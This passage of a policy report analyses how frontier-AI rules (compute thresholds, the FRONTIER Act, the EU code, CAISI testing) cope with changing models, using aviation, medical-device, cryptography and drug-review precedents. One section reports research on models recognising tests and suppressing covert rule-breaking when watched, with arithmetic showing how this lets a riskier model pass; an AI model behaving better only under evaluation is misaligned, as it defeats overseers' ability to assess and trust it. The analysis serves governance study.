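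The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, settles one of these questions by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) in its definition, but it does not mention synthetic data or computing at run time. Caputo thinks the EU's phrase "cumulative compute used for training" would have to be stretched quite far to cover the new sources of capability.

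The most powerful models still exceed any threshold that was under discussion when Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote, as they expected. David Sacks puts today's leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argues that a low threshold covers too much. In October he objected to a draft bill written by Anthropic, saying it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill classifies models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems.

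A compute threshold can go out of date in two ways at once. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. As algorithms improve, dangerous capabilities become possible below the threshold, which is the worry about o1-mini and a reason to lower it. Changing one number cannot correct both errors, and it matters a great deal who may change it and in which direction.

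| Threshold | Who can change it | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, 10²⁶ | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only |
| California S.B. 53, 10²⁶ | The state legislature, with yearly advice from officials | Up or down |

The European Commission can also decide that a model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold poses systemic risk. Caputo doubts that this power will replace the threshold in practice, because the EU's AI Office has too few staff to examine every general-purpose model. The threshold gives the office an initial list of models to examine.

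### Up but not down

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act as introduced lets the Under Secretary "increase" the compute threshold by regulation, along with the revenue and spending thresholds that determine how heavy a developer's duties are. The Under Secretary must review all of them at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision with reasons. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation is published, and it applies only to obligations that arise later.

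The same section requires each threshold to be set at the level best calculated to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithms when setting it. This is hard to reconcile with a power only to raise thresholds, because better algorithms are generally a reason to lower them.

Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is the first to reach some dangerous capability. After that, better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same capability to a third each year. This is close to the central estimate of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the requirement had been halving about every eight months. After t years, a developer needs

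2 × 10²⁶ / 3^t operations.

| Years after the first such model | Operations needed | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | No |

The requirement drops below the American threshold in less than eight months and below the European one in about two years and nine months.

At the two-year review, the Under Secretary would see that the threshold had to fall to about 2.2 × 10²⁵ to cover every new model with this capability. But the Under Secretary could only raise it or leave it alone, and lowering it would take an act of Congress.

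A power to raise or lower the threshold would help, but only partly. If the regulation took a year to write and another six months to come into force, the compute needed would fall by a further factor of five in the meantime, to 4.3 × 10²⁴. Officials would therefore have to set the threshold for the technology they expected when the regulation took effect, and a developer could challenge that forecast in court.

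The bill defines frontier models entirely by compute, so a model below the threshold escapes two safeguards. A developer's published safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, and the government can use its emergency suspension power only on frontier models. A company might spend 20 billion dollars on AI and still owe no duties under the framework for an efficient model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

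Two reasonable arguments support the one-way rule. It assures small companies that officials will not gradually extend the law to them, which investors may value. People may also have developed defences against a capability by the time it becomes cheap. Anthropic hoped to allow for this with hacking by giving Mythos to selected partners first. However, the law could protect small companies without relying on the compute threshold. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's summary of the July bill, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years have to hire an independent verification organisation. If officials lowered the compute threshold, a small developer's main duties would be to publish a report on each model and notify the government of serious incidents.

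The 180-day delay is also strange. A waiting period normally gives companies time to prepare for new duties, but raising a threshold removes duties. Perhaps the drafters used a standard clause, or wrote it when the thresholds could still be lowered as well as raised.

It is unclear whether the November revision keeps the one-way rule, because the full text promised in Trahan's release on Targeted News Service had not appeared by early December. Changing "increase" to "adjust" in section 3(f), with a matching change to the review, would remove the rule.

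### Spending, companies and capabilities

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the law's coverage on the company than on the model. A developer would be covered if, for example, its yearly spending on AI research or computing exceeded a set amount. (Ball joined the White House science office after they wrote the paper.) They estimate that in 2025 only five to ten American firms were building frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each.

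A spending trigger should stay useful for longer than a compute trigger. A company that moves its money from larger training runs to longer run-time reasoning remains covered, and accountants already know how to measure its spending. A spending trigger also suits risks that do not come from a single model, such as an employee stealing the company's research secrets or sabotaging an internal safety system. US banking and insurance regulators have long supervised companies in this way, partly because financial products change quickly.

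Legislators have begun to add such triggers to compute thresholds. The FRONTIER Act was developed as part of a wider proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the wider proposal's draft added a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer, which the laws of California, New York and Illinois had not done. The FRONTIER Act itself covers a company only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The company's revenue and spending then determine which further duties apply. The bill therefore has most of the weaknesses of a compute threshold, even though it also takes revenue and spending into account.

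A law that used spending alone could miss a small company that trains a dangerous model very cheaply or makes a published model more dangerous. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3 at under 6 million dollars, although its earlier research and its chips cost far more. A spending trigger works best if dangerous capabilities appear first at rich companies, as they generally have so far, and regulators can prepare before others catch up.

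A threshold based on tested capability is closest to the actual concern, as one based on the number of passengers was for lifeboats. Executive Order 14409 uses this kind of threshold for hacking, which it measures with a classified benchmark. The threshold does not need changing when algorithms improve, because a model that can break into a network fails the test however efficient it is.

But someone has to run the test before anyone knows whether the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that such properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. They see the main purpose of regulation at this stage as learning about the risks. A law that applies only after a developer has demonstrated a danger would come too late for that.

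It seems best to use spending to decide which companies must look for dangerous capabilities, and test results to decide what they must do about them. Officials would still need a way, such as the Commission's power to designate individual models, to cover efficient newcomers that spend less than the threshold. They would also depend heavily on the tests, which have been going out of date faster than the thresholds.

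### When every model scores near the top

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is a typical case. They found that people with or studying for doctorates in the relevant subject answered 65 per cent of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 answered 39 per cent. By the end of 2025, several models scored above 90 per cent.

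Tests of dangerous capabilities have gone out of date in the same way. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) covers practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions chosen to match their own expertise, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent. If a regulator had set the danger threshold at expert performance, a model would already have scored twice that when the test was published.

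Anthropic wrote in its *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) that the model had saturated all of the company's current cyber evaluations. METR had a related problem when it estimated the length of software task that the same model could complete half the time. It estimated about 14.5 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours because METR had too few sufficiently hard tasks. An official applying a 24-hour threshold could not have said whether the model exceeded it.

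High scores are also hard to interpret because answer keys can contain errors. If the key to a 200-question test is wrong for six questions, a perfect model would score about 97 per cent. Two models at 95 and 97 per cent differ by only four questions, which could easily be luck, yet one may be far better at work that the test does not include. The questions may also have been in the models' training data. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, after it found both faulty tests and signs that models had learned the solutions.

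When a test becomes saturated, the effect on a fixed pass mark depends on what the mark is for. If a score above 60 per cent means that a model needs stronger safeguards, and every new model scores 95, the mark still gives a correct warning but cannot show which models need the strongest safeguards. If a score above 60 means that a safeguard works, developers will have trained against the known questions, and a high score may show only that they prepared well. Carmakers prepared for the NEDC, the EU's former emissions test, in the same way. If officials switch to a harder test, they also have to work out a new mark, because 60 per cent no longer means the same thing. The European Commission likewise had to convert its CO2 limits when it replaced the NEDC.

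### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts under Yoshua Bengio, concluded that it had become more common for models to make this distinction.

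Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, made these actions much rarer. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the test.

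A little arithmetic shows what this does to a pass mark. Let d be the rate at which a model misbehaves in ordinary use, and q the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in a test it has recognised, and otherwise behaves as usual, the assessor will measure

d × (1 − q).

Suppose the rule allows misbehaviour in at most 1 per cent of tests. A model fails if it misbehaves 2 per cent of the time and recognises none of the tests. If it learns to recognise 80 per cent of them and behaves well in those, its measured rate falls to 0.4 per cent and it passes, although its users are no safer. A successor that misbehaves 4 per cent of the time but recognises 95 per cent of tests would score 0.2 per cent, half the old model's measured rate, despite misbehaving twice as often in use.

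Real models are less consistent than this, and many show no sign of changing their behaviour during a test. But an assessor who sees a score fall from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent needs an estimate of q to know whether the fall is an improvement. In this example, lowering the pass mark to 0.3 per cent would reject the safer model and accept the more dangerous one.

After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU began to require emissions tests on public roads, with instruments attached to the exhaust. Assessors of AI models could similarly compare a model's test results with records of its behavior in ordinary use. Those records contain users' private conversations and companies' confidential work, and the developer holds most of them.

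## How do regimes assess products that keep changing?

Even a good test measures a product only as it was when tested. Developers keep changing their models after release by training them further, adjusting their filters and connecting them to new tools, so a regulator has to decide which changes need a new assessment.

Makers will put off improvements, including fixes for known faults, if every change needs a full assessment. But if changes can go ahead based on an old approval, the old design and the assumptions behind it may stay in use for decades. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and cryptographic software have each tried a different compromise.

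### A 1967 aircraft with bigger engines

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of a design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it. A maker that changes the design can usually apply to amend the certificate, which takes less work than getting a new one. *Changes requiring a new type certificate* (2000), in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again.

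The FAA once let an amended aircraft design follow the safety rules that applied when the aircraft was first certified. The agency's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that small changes added up to aircraft very different from the originals. In 2000 the FAA therefore adopted the changed-product rule, Section 21.101 of its regulations, which requires a manufacturer to show that the change and the areas it affects meet the standards in force on the date of the application.

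The current text, in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, still lets makers use older standards if a change is not significant, for parts of the aircraft that the change does not affect, or where the latest standard would add little safety or be impractical. The FAA has to consider each change together with earlier ones when deciding whether it is significant. A change automatically counts as significant if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold.

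The Boeing 737 was first certified in December 1967, and the 737 MAX was its twelfth derivative, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, prepared by the Democratic majority's staff in 2020. In January 2011, the head of Boeing's airliner business expected to build a new small aircraft. But Airbus was offering its A320 with more efficient engines, and that spring American Airlines told Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of A320s. By August, Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737 instead.

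The 737 sits low on the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high. If the sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly, as it did on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 189 and 157 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

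Boeing had some warning in November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator. FAA guidance allowed four seconds, and the pilot described the result as catastrophic. In 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the company did not re-evaluate the system afterward. The chief project engineer approved the redesign without knowing that it depended on one sensor.

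Boeing also had a financial reason to keep the MAX similar to the previous 737. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching to the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Any maker that relies on similarity to an approved product has an incentive to play down the differences.

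The FAA chartered an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine the 737 MAX's certification. The panel found that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). AIN also reports that some assumptions about how fast pilots react were decades old. HMG Aerospace's *Boeing CEO loses chairman role due to MAX crisis* quotes the panel's finding that MCAS had evolved "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system" without adequate communication. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function during certification.

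The panel also urged the FAA to consider whether aircraft like the MAX should need entirely new certificates, FlightGlobal reported. Requiring one for the MAX probably would not have been enough to prevent the crashes. The changed-product rule already gave the FAA grounds to examine MCAS because it was a new feature. A new certificate might have prompted someone to look at the aircraft as a whole, but the FAA would still have depended on Boeing to explain what MCAS did.

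The cockpit alerts are a clearer case of an old design surviving. The MAX lacks the central display that helps pilots of newer airliners decide which warning to deal with first. Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the aircraft from parts of a newer standard on alerts. The *Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that the company had estimated full compliance would cost more than $10 billion.

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. It also directed the agency to require a safety assessment of each significant design change, using realistic pilot reaction times, and an updated assessment if the design changed again. These requirements quite directly address what went wrong with MCAS in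 2016.

The act was less successful in requiring modern alerts. It barred the FAA from certifying large aircraft after December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system. Two further versions of the MAX were not ready by then, and Congress exempted them in return for two extra safety features across the MAX family. Boeing reasonably argued that pilots who fly several versions of an aircraft may make mistakes if the alerts differ, but the same argument would apply to any later version. The exceptions in the changed-product rule also remain, although the act required the FAA to re-examine amended certificates with foreign regulators.

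### Medical devices and their ancestors

Many medical devices reach the American market by being compared with an older product. Congress created this route, named 510(k) after a section of the law, when it extended the FDA's powers over devices in 1976. The FDA clears a new device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences do not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness.

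A cleared device can then serve as the predicate for the next one. The chain may lead back to a product sold before 1976 that the FDA never assessed for safety. Each device may differ only slightly from its predicate, even if the first and last have little in common.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one of these chains in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013. They followed it back through 95 devices and more than five decades from DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. Surgeons had largely abandoned the early metal-on-metal hips among the ASR XL's ancestors, partly because too many came loose. DePuy did not have to run a clinical trial of the new combination before selling it. The company recalled the implant in August 2010, after British data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

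A recall does not remove from the market later devices that were cleared on the basis of the recalled one. A maker can even use a voluntarily recalled device as the predicate for a new one, unless the FDA took the recalled device off the market or a court found that it violated the law.

In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that the 510(k) process could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness. A device's equivalence to a product that nobody has assessed is little evidence that it is safe or effective. The committee recommended replacing the process rather than repairing it, though it did not claim that the devices on sale were generally unsafe. The FDA declined to abandon the process, and most devices that need FDA review still go through it.

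This looks like lock-in, but the evidence is incomplete. The committee left the design of a replacement to the FDA, so there was no detailed alternative to compare with 510(k). The comparison would also have to include the benefit to patients of getting minor improvements quickly, which is the main argument for keeping 510(k).

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The maker of a cleared medical device needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a program that uses AI, this could mean a new submission almost every time the maker retrained it. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve *predetermined change control plans*. The maker describes in its original application what it expects to change, how it will test each change and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those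 changes without applying again.

Suppose a program looks for strokes in brain scans from two brands of scanner. Its plan might allow the maker to retrain it for a third brand if the new version finds at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a set of scans kept out of training. Under the plan, the maker could not release a version that found only 93 per cent. The plan would not cover a version that also looks for tumours, regardless of its score, because that would be a new intended use.

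Congress also prevented these changes from extending the chain of predicates. A competitor that claims equivalence to the stroke program must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one the maker produced later under its plan.

The approach works best if the maker can foresee how the program will change and the test stays valid. If hospitals started using a different kind of scan, the program could keep passing the old test while becoming less reliable for patients.

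### A certificate for one version

US agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information need products that meet a federal standard called FIPS 140. The standard applies to the cryptographic module, the component that encrypts data and handles the keys. An accredited laboratory tests the module. A joint programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian counterpart then reviews the results and issues a certificate for that exact version of the module.

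A NIST certificate for a cryptographic module covers a specific version, so everyone knows what the examiners checked. But if someone finds a flaw and the maker patches it, the certificate doesn't cover the patched version. NIST has shorter procedures for minor changes and security fixes, but the maker still has to involve a laboratory and wait for a decision. In the meantime, an agency can run the certified version with a known flaw or the repaired version without a certificate. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, adopted a policy in January 2025 that gives providers more freedom to use patched modules.

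Published estimates of the wait vary widely. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* suggested in April 2026 that modules waited nearly two years before NIST began its review, and that certification took 18 to 30 months in total. It estimated the cost at $200,000 or more.

NIST's own figures from 24 November look much better. Its *Modules In Process List* contained 182 modules that day. In slides, Lawlor (2025) gave the number for September 2025 as 236 and estimated that the programme had only about 15 staff. Twelve modules were waiting for a review to start, and eight of them had waited less than four weeks. The other four, all from the SK hynix group, had waited between 11 and 16 months. They may not have been waiting for NIST, because a review cannot start until the laboratory has paid a fee.

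The list gives the date when each module entered its current stage, so it does not show how long the whole process takes. One maker, SafeLogic, submitted a module on 19 May 2026, according to Archer's *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (2026). Six months later, NIST listed it as still resolving reviewers' comments. Six months is well short of two years, but it excludes the laboratory's testing and is a long time to run software with a known flaw. NIST and the laboratories are working to automate parts of the process, according to atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* (2026).

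Replacing the standard itself took far longer. NIST published a draft of FIPS 140-3 in 2007, six years after its predecessor, FIPS 140-2, but did not approve a final version until 2019. Agencies could buy products with 140-2 certificates until 21 September 2026. After that, NIST planned to move those certificates to a historical list, which allows agencies to keep the modules only in existing systems. Certificates under the new standard last five years.

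Makers had to stop updating their old certificates about a year before the deadline. By October 2025, Lawlor was warning in slides that makers could no longer submit changed modules under 140-2, so a maker who fixed a flaw could not get the fixed version certified without meeting the new standard.

### When is an updated model a new one?

A new tool or a looser filter can make a frontier model more dangerous even if its weights stay the same. A rule that covers only changes to the model itself, as a FIPS certificate covers a version of a module, would miss such changes.

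The EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system, such as hiring software, undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications. The FDA's change control plans are based on a similar idea.

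For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on its code of practice. A developer that signs the code must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think the argument for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples of such grounds include further training, access to additional tools and more computing at run time. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before offering the changed model in the EU. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers themselves decide which changes are material.

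The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are adding a feature, publishing the weights and giving customers a new way to fine-tune the model. The definition is nearly circular, because a developer would use it to find out whether a change requires an assessment. The definition is also unclear about whether retraining counts if the developer deploys the retrained model in the same way as before. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write more precise criteria.

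Those criteria will need to specify which earlier version to compare the changed model with. Suppose a developer needs a new assessment whenever an update raises a model's success rate on a hacking test by more than 5 percentage points, and each monthly update raises it by 4 points. If officials compare each update with the previous month's version, no update requires an assessment, even though the rate rises from 10 per cent to 58 per cent in a year. If they compare it with the last assessed version, the second update requires an assessment, because the rate has risen by 8 points. The FAA's rule deals with this by considering earlier changes together. The FRONTIER Act leaves the choice to the Under Secretary.

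The bill has stricter rules for models that the government has suspended. Unless it provides otherwise, an emergency order suspending a model also covers fine-tuned and compressed versions of that model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A developer could not avoid the order by releasing a closely related model, whereas the maker of a hip implant can use a recalled device as the predicate for a new one.

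### One new tool under six sets of rules

Suppose an assessor examines a model on 1 March and finds its risks acceptable. The model can write code, but a person has to run it. By 1 June, the developer wants to add a tool that lets the model run code and connect to other machines. In tests, the model broke into 2 of 20 practice networks without the tool and 9 of 20 with it. The table shows how each approach would handle this change, treating the three older regimes as if they covered AI.

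| Approach | What happens on 1 June |
|---|---|
| Changed-product rule | The March assessment assumed that a person would run the code, so the change is significant. The tool and the areas it affects must meet current standards before release, with exceptions where that is impractical. |
| 510(k) | If a competitor already has approval for a model with a similar tool, the developer can claim equivalence. If not, the tool may need a fuller review. |
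| Change control plan | If the March plan allowed new tools with up to 4 break-ins, the developer must apply again. With 3 break-ins, it could have released the tool that day. |
| FIPS 140 | The certificate covers only the March version. The developer can keep offering that version while it seeks a certificate for the new one. |
| EU code of practice | If the change is material, the developer must finish a new risk assessment before release, but does not need an official's approval. |
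| FRONTIER Act | If the tool is a substantial modification, the developer must publish a report no later than the launch. An outside assessor may not report until afterwards. |

Under the 510(k) approach, the result depends on whether a competitor has already added a similar tool. The first developer to do so might face a demanding review, while the tenth could rely on the previous nine tools, even if the early reviewers had missed something.

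The FRONTIER Act would allow the longest gap between launch and outside scrutiny. The largest developers would need an IVO's report at least every six months, so the next one might not be due until 1 September. The IVO would have to report sooner if it determined that its earlier finding was no longer valid, but the bill sets no deadline for that determination. If the IVO made that determination on 10 June, its report would be due by 17 June and the developer's reply by 24 June. The IVO would then have until 1 July to give an opinion on the reply. The developer would have until 8 July to send its response to the Under Secretary, by which time customers might have been using the tool for five weeks.

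Officials could act earlier, but only if someone noticed that the tool was dangerous. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time, and the Secretary of Commerce may suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

A change control plan seems the best fit for this case, because developers add tools often and can plan for many of them. The FDA limits such plans partly by a device's intended use, which would not work for a general-purpose model. An AI regulator would have to set limits on test results instead, and could approve a dangerous change if the model detected the test and behaved differently. It would also need an exception for urgent security fixes, so that customers did not have to choose between a safe version and an approved one. Developers could release those fixes at once and have them assessed afterwards, as long as someone checked that they added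 no new features.

### Changes inside the company

Developers also use models inside the company, often before any public release. Kwon and Casper explain that staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse harmful requests. A company may also let an internal model read its private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. An assessment of the public version would reveal little about these uses.

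It is also hard to decide when to reassess an internal model. Customers want a version that stays stable for a while, which gives assessors something definite to examine. Employees can often work with a model that changes from day to day, so a company may never have a reason to declare a new version.

Kwon and Casper examined how four sets of rules treated AI systems that companies use internally, as of January 2026. The EU AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for those that exist solely for scientific research. California and New York require quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, but neither defines which changes need a new disclosure between summaries. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill from 2025, would have had no way to enforce its requirements on models that never left the company.

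The FRONTIER Act would go somewhat further. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a new internal tool would not require a published report. But an IVO would have to consider the largest developers' internal use, and companies above a lower spending threshold would normally send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from such use every three months. If engineers started using the tool from the example on 2 April, just after a summary was sent, the next one might not be due until early July.

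Outsiders can see a public launch, but they usually learn about internal use only if the company tells them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where the NRC has inspectors on site with access to monitoring data. Inspectors at an AI company would still need to know which changes mattered. Requiring an assessment for every internal update could halt ordinary research, since staff may alter an experimental model several times a day.

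It might be more practical to require an assessment before a model receives certain permissions, such as the ability to start training runs or change the code that runs the company's products. A company probably changes these permissions less often than it changes the model, and its security team should already have a record of them.

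## Who carries out the assessments, and how does that affect change?

A company's record of permissions helps only if an assessor reads it, sees that something important has changed and adapts the test. How readily that happens depends partly on who the assessor works for. A government office can do the testing itself or license private firms to do it, or each developer can choose and pay its own assessor.

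Any assessor adopting a new method needs time to write the test, learn to use it and run older models through it for comparison. In The Markup's *Everyone is judging AI by these tests* (2024), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, says a popular benchmark is hard to abandon because people want to make this comparison. The other drawbacks and benefits of changing methods depend on who carries out the assessments.

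| | Government office | Licensed private firm | Firm the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of a new method | Takes staff away from current tests | May need the regulator's approval | May lose the client |
| Who gains from the old method | Officials who used it to clear models | Licensed firms that already know it | Developers that already pass it |
| If capacity runs short | Models wait, or reviewers hurry | The regulator postpones the duty | Developers hire whoever is available |

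### Testing by the government

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its budget is $15 million, which Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, considers too small for reliable and systematic assessment. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, the amount in the original draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, classified computing facilities and experts who could earn more in industry cost more than running models, so they would probably take most of the extra money.

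A government office can adopt a harder test without worrying about losing developers as clients. But in a small office, the people who would write the next test are also running the current one. When a model has a launch date, they will usually postpone work on the new test, which has no deadline.

Officials may also hesitate to replace a test because doing so casts doubt on the models that passed it. This is one reason to worry about the role of the National Security Agency (NSA) under Executive Order 14409, because its director helps to set the cyber benchmark and also applies it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this arrangement leaves no outside body with the right expertise to catch mistakes. It proposes giving some of the work to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not rely on developers' money.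 However, these centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could probably find a fault in the benchmark but might be reluctant to press the point if the agency disagreed.

A government tester is also close to politicians. Sexton notes that the June order against Anthropic's Fable followed a warning from another company, not a systematic evaluation. That company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier testing. If the same department tests models and controls their release, developers may suspect that a new test is aimed at one of them.

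Khan nevertheless thinks Congress should seriously consider government assessors. Private assessors are useful when there is too much work for officials, as with the many cloud services that want to sell to US agencies. Because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. Khan accepts that the workload could grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally, and that a mix of public and private assessors would then be reasonable.

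### What deadlines did to drug reviews

If a government office has too few reviewers, companies wait longer for decisions. American drug companies complained about these delays throughout the 1980s, and in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge them fees to pay for more staff. In return, the agency agreed to review most ordinary applications within twelve months, later reduced to ten, and most urgent ones within six.

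Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, studied the effects of review deadlines with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), they found that approvals had begun to bunch in the weeks just before a deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline with drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95 per cent confidence interval |
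|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| "Black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2 per cent of the other drugs were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 per cent of the drugs approved just before a deadline were also withdrawn. The intervals are wide because withdrawals and severe warnings are rare, so a few drugs make a large difference to the estimates.

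FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study contained data errors and that their own analysis showed no significant difference. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and said the main pattern remained. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

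Neither study was an experiment, so the result could reflect difficult applications, which might take longer to review and also involve riskier drugs. But the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken longer still, so difficulty alone does not easily explain the result. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found something similar in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021). Regulators in several countries approved unusually many drugs in December, at the end of other months and before holidays, and patients reported more harm from those drugs. A drug's risk does not depend on the calendar, so this pattern makes hurried reviews a more likely cause.

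Deadlines can still be worth having. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews under the fee system had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting useful drugs to patients sooner. They estimated that at most about 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs that were later withdrawn.

### OpenAI's deadline for CAISI

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed his executive order, proposes a deadline for AI evaluations. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block their release. If it missed the deadline for lack of staff, hardware or other resources, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

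When the FDA misses a deadline, it may have to explain itself to Congress, but the drug stays off the market. OpenAI's rule is closer to the automatic approval in the 1938 drug law, which Congress abolished in 1962. Under that law, the FDA could still refuse a drug, whereas CAISI could not stop a model even if it finished its evaluation on time. If CAISI missed the deadline, the public would lose the evaluation and the developer's published response to it.

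OpenAI is reasonably concerned that, without a time limit, an underfunded office could hold up a useful product for months and the developer could do nothing about it. But as Khan points out, a time limit would weaken the requirement most when CAISI was busiest.

Suppose CAISI has two teams, each team needs three weeks per model, and the deadline is 30 days. If two developers submit models on 1 May, both evaluations are ready by 22 May. If four submit that day, perhaps because each wants to match its rivals, the last two evaluations are not ready until 12 June. Under OpenAI's proposal, those two models could go on sale on 31 May, before their evaluations are finished. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, and in this case a two-week extension would be enough to evaluate all four.

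A strict deadline could also keep old tests in use. An examiner with 30 days will prefer a test that reliably takes 20 days to a better one that nobody has tried, especially if overrunning means the model is released without an evaluation. CAISI could avoid this by trying new tests on models that are already public, but it would need staff who were not busy with the next deadline.

### How credit ratings became part of the law

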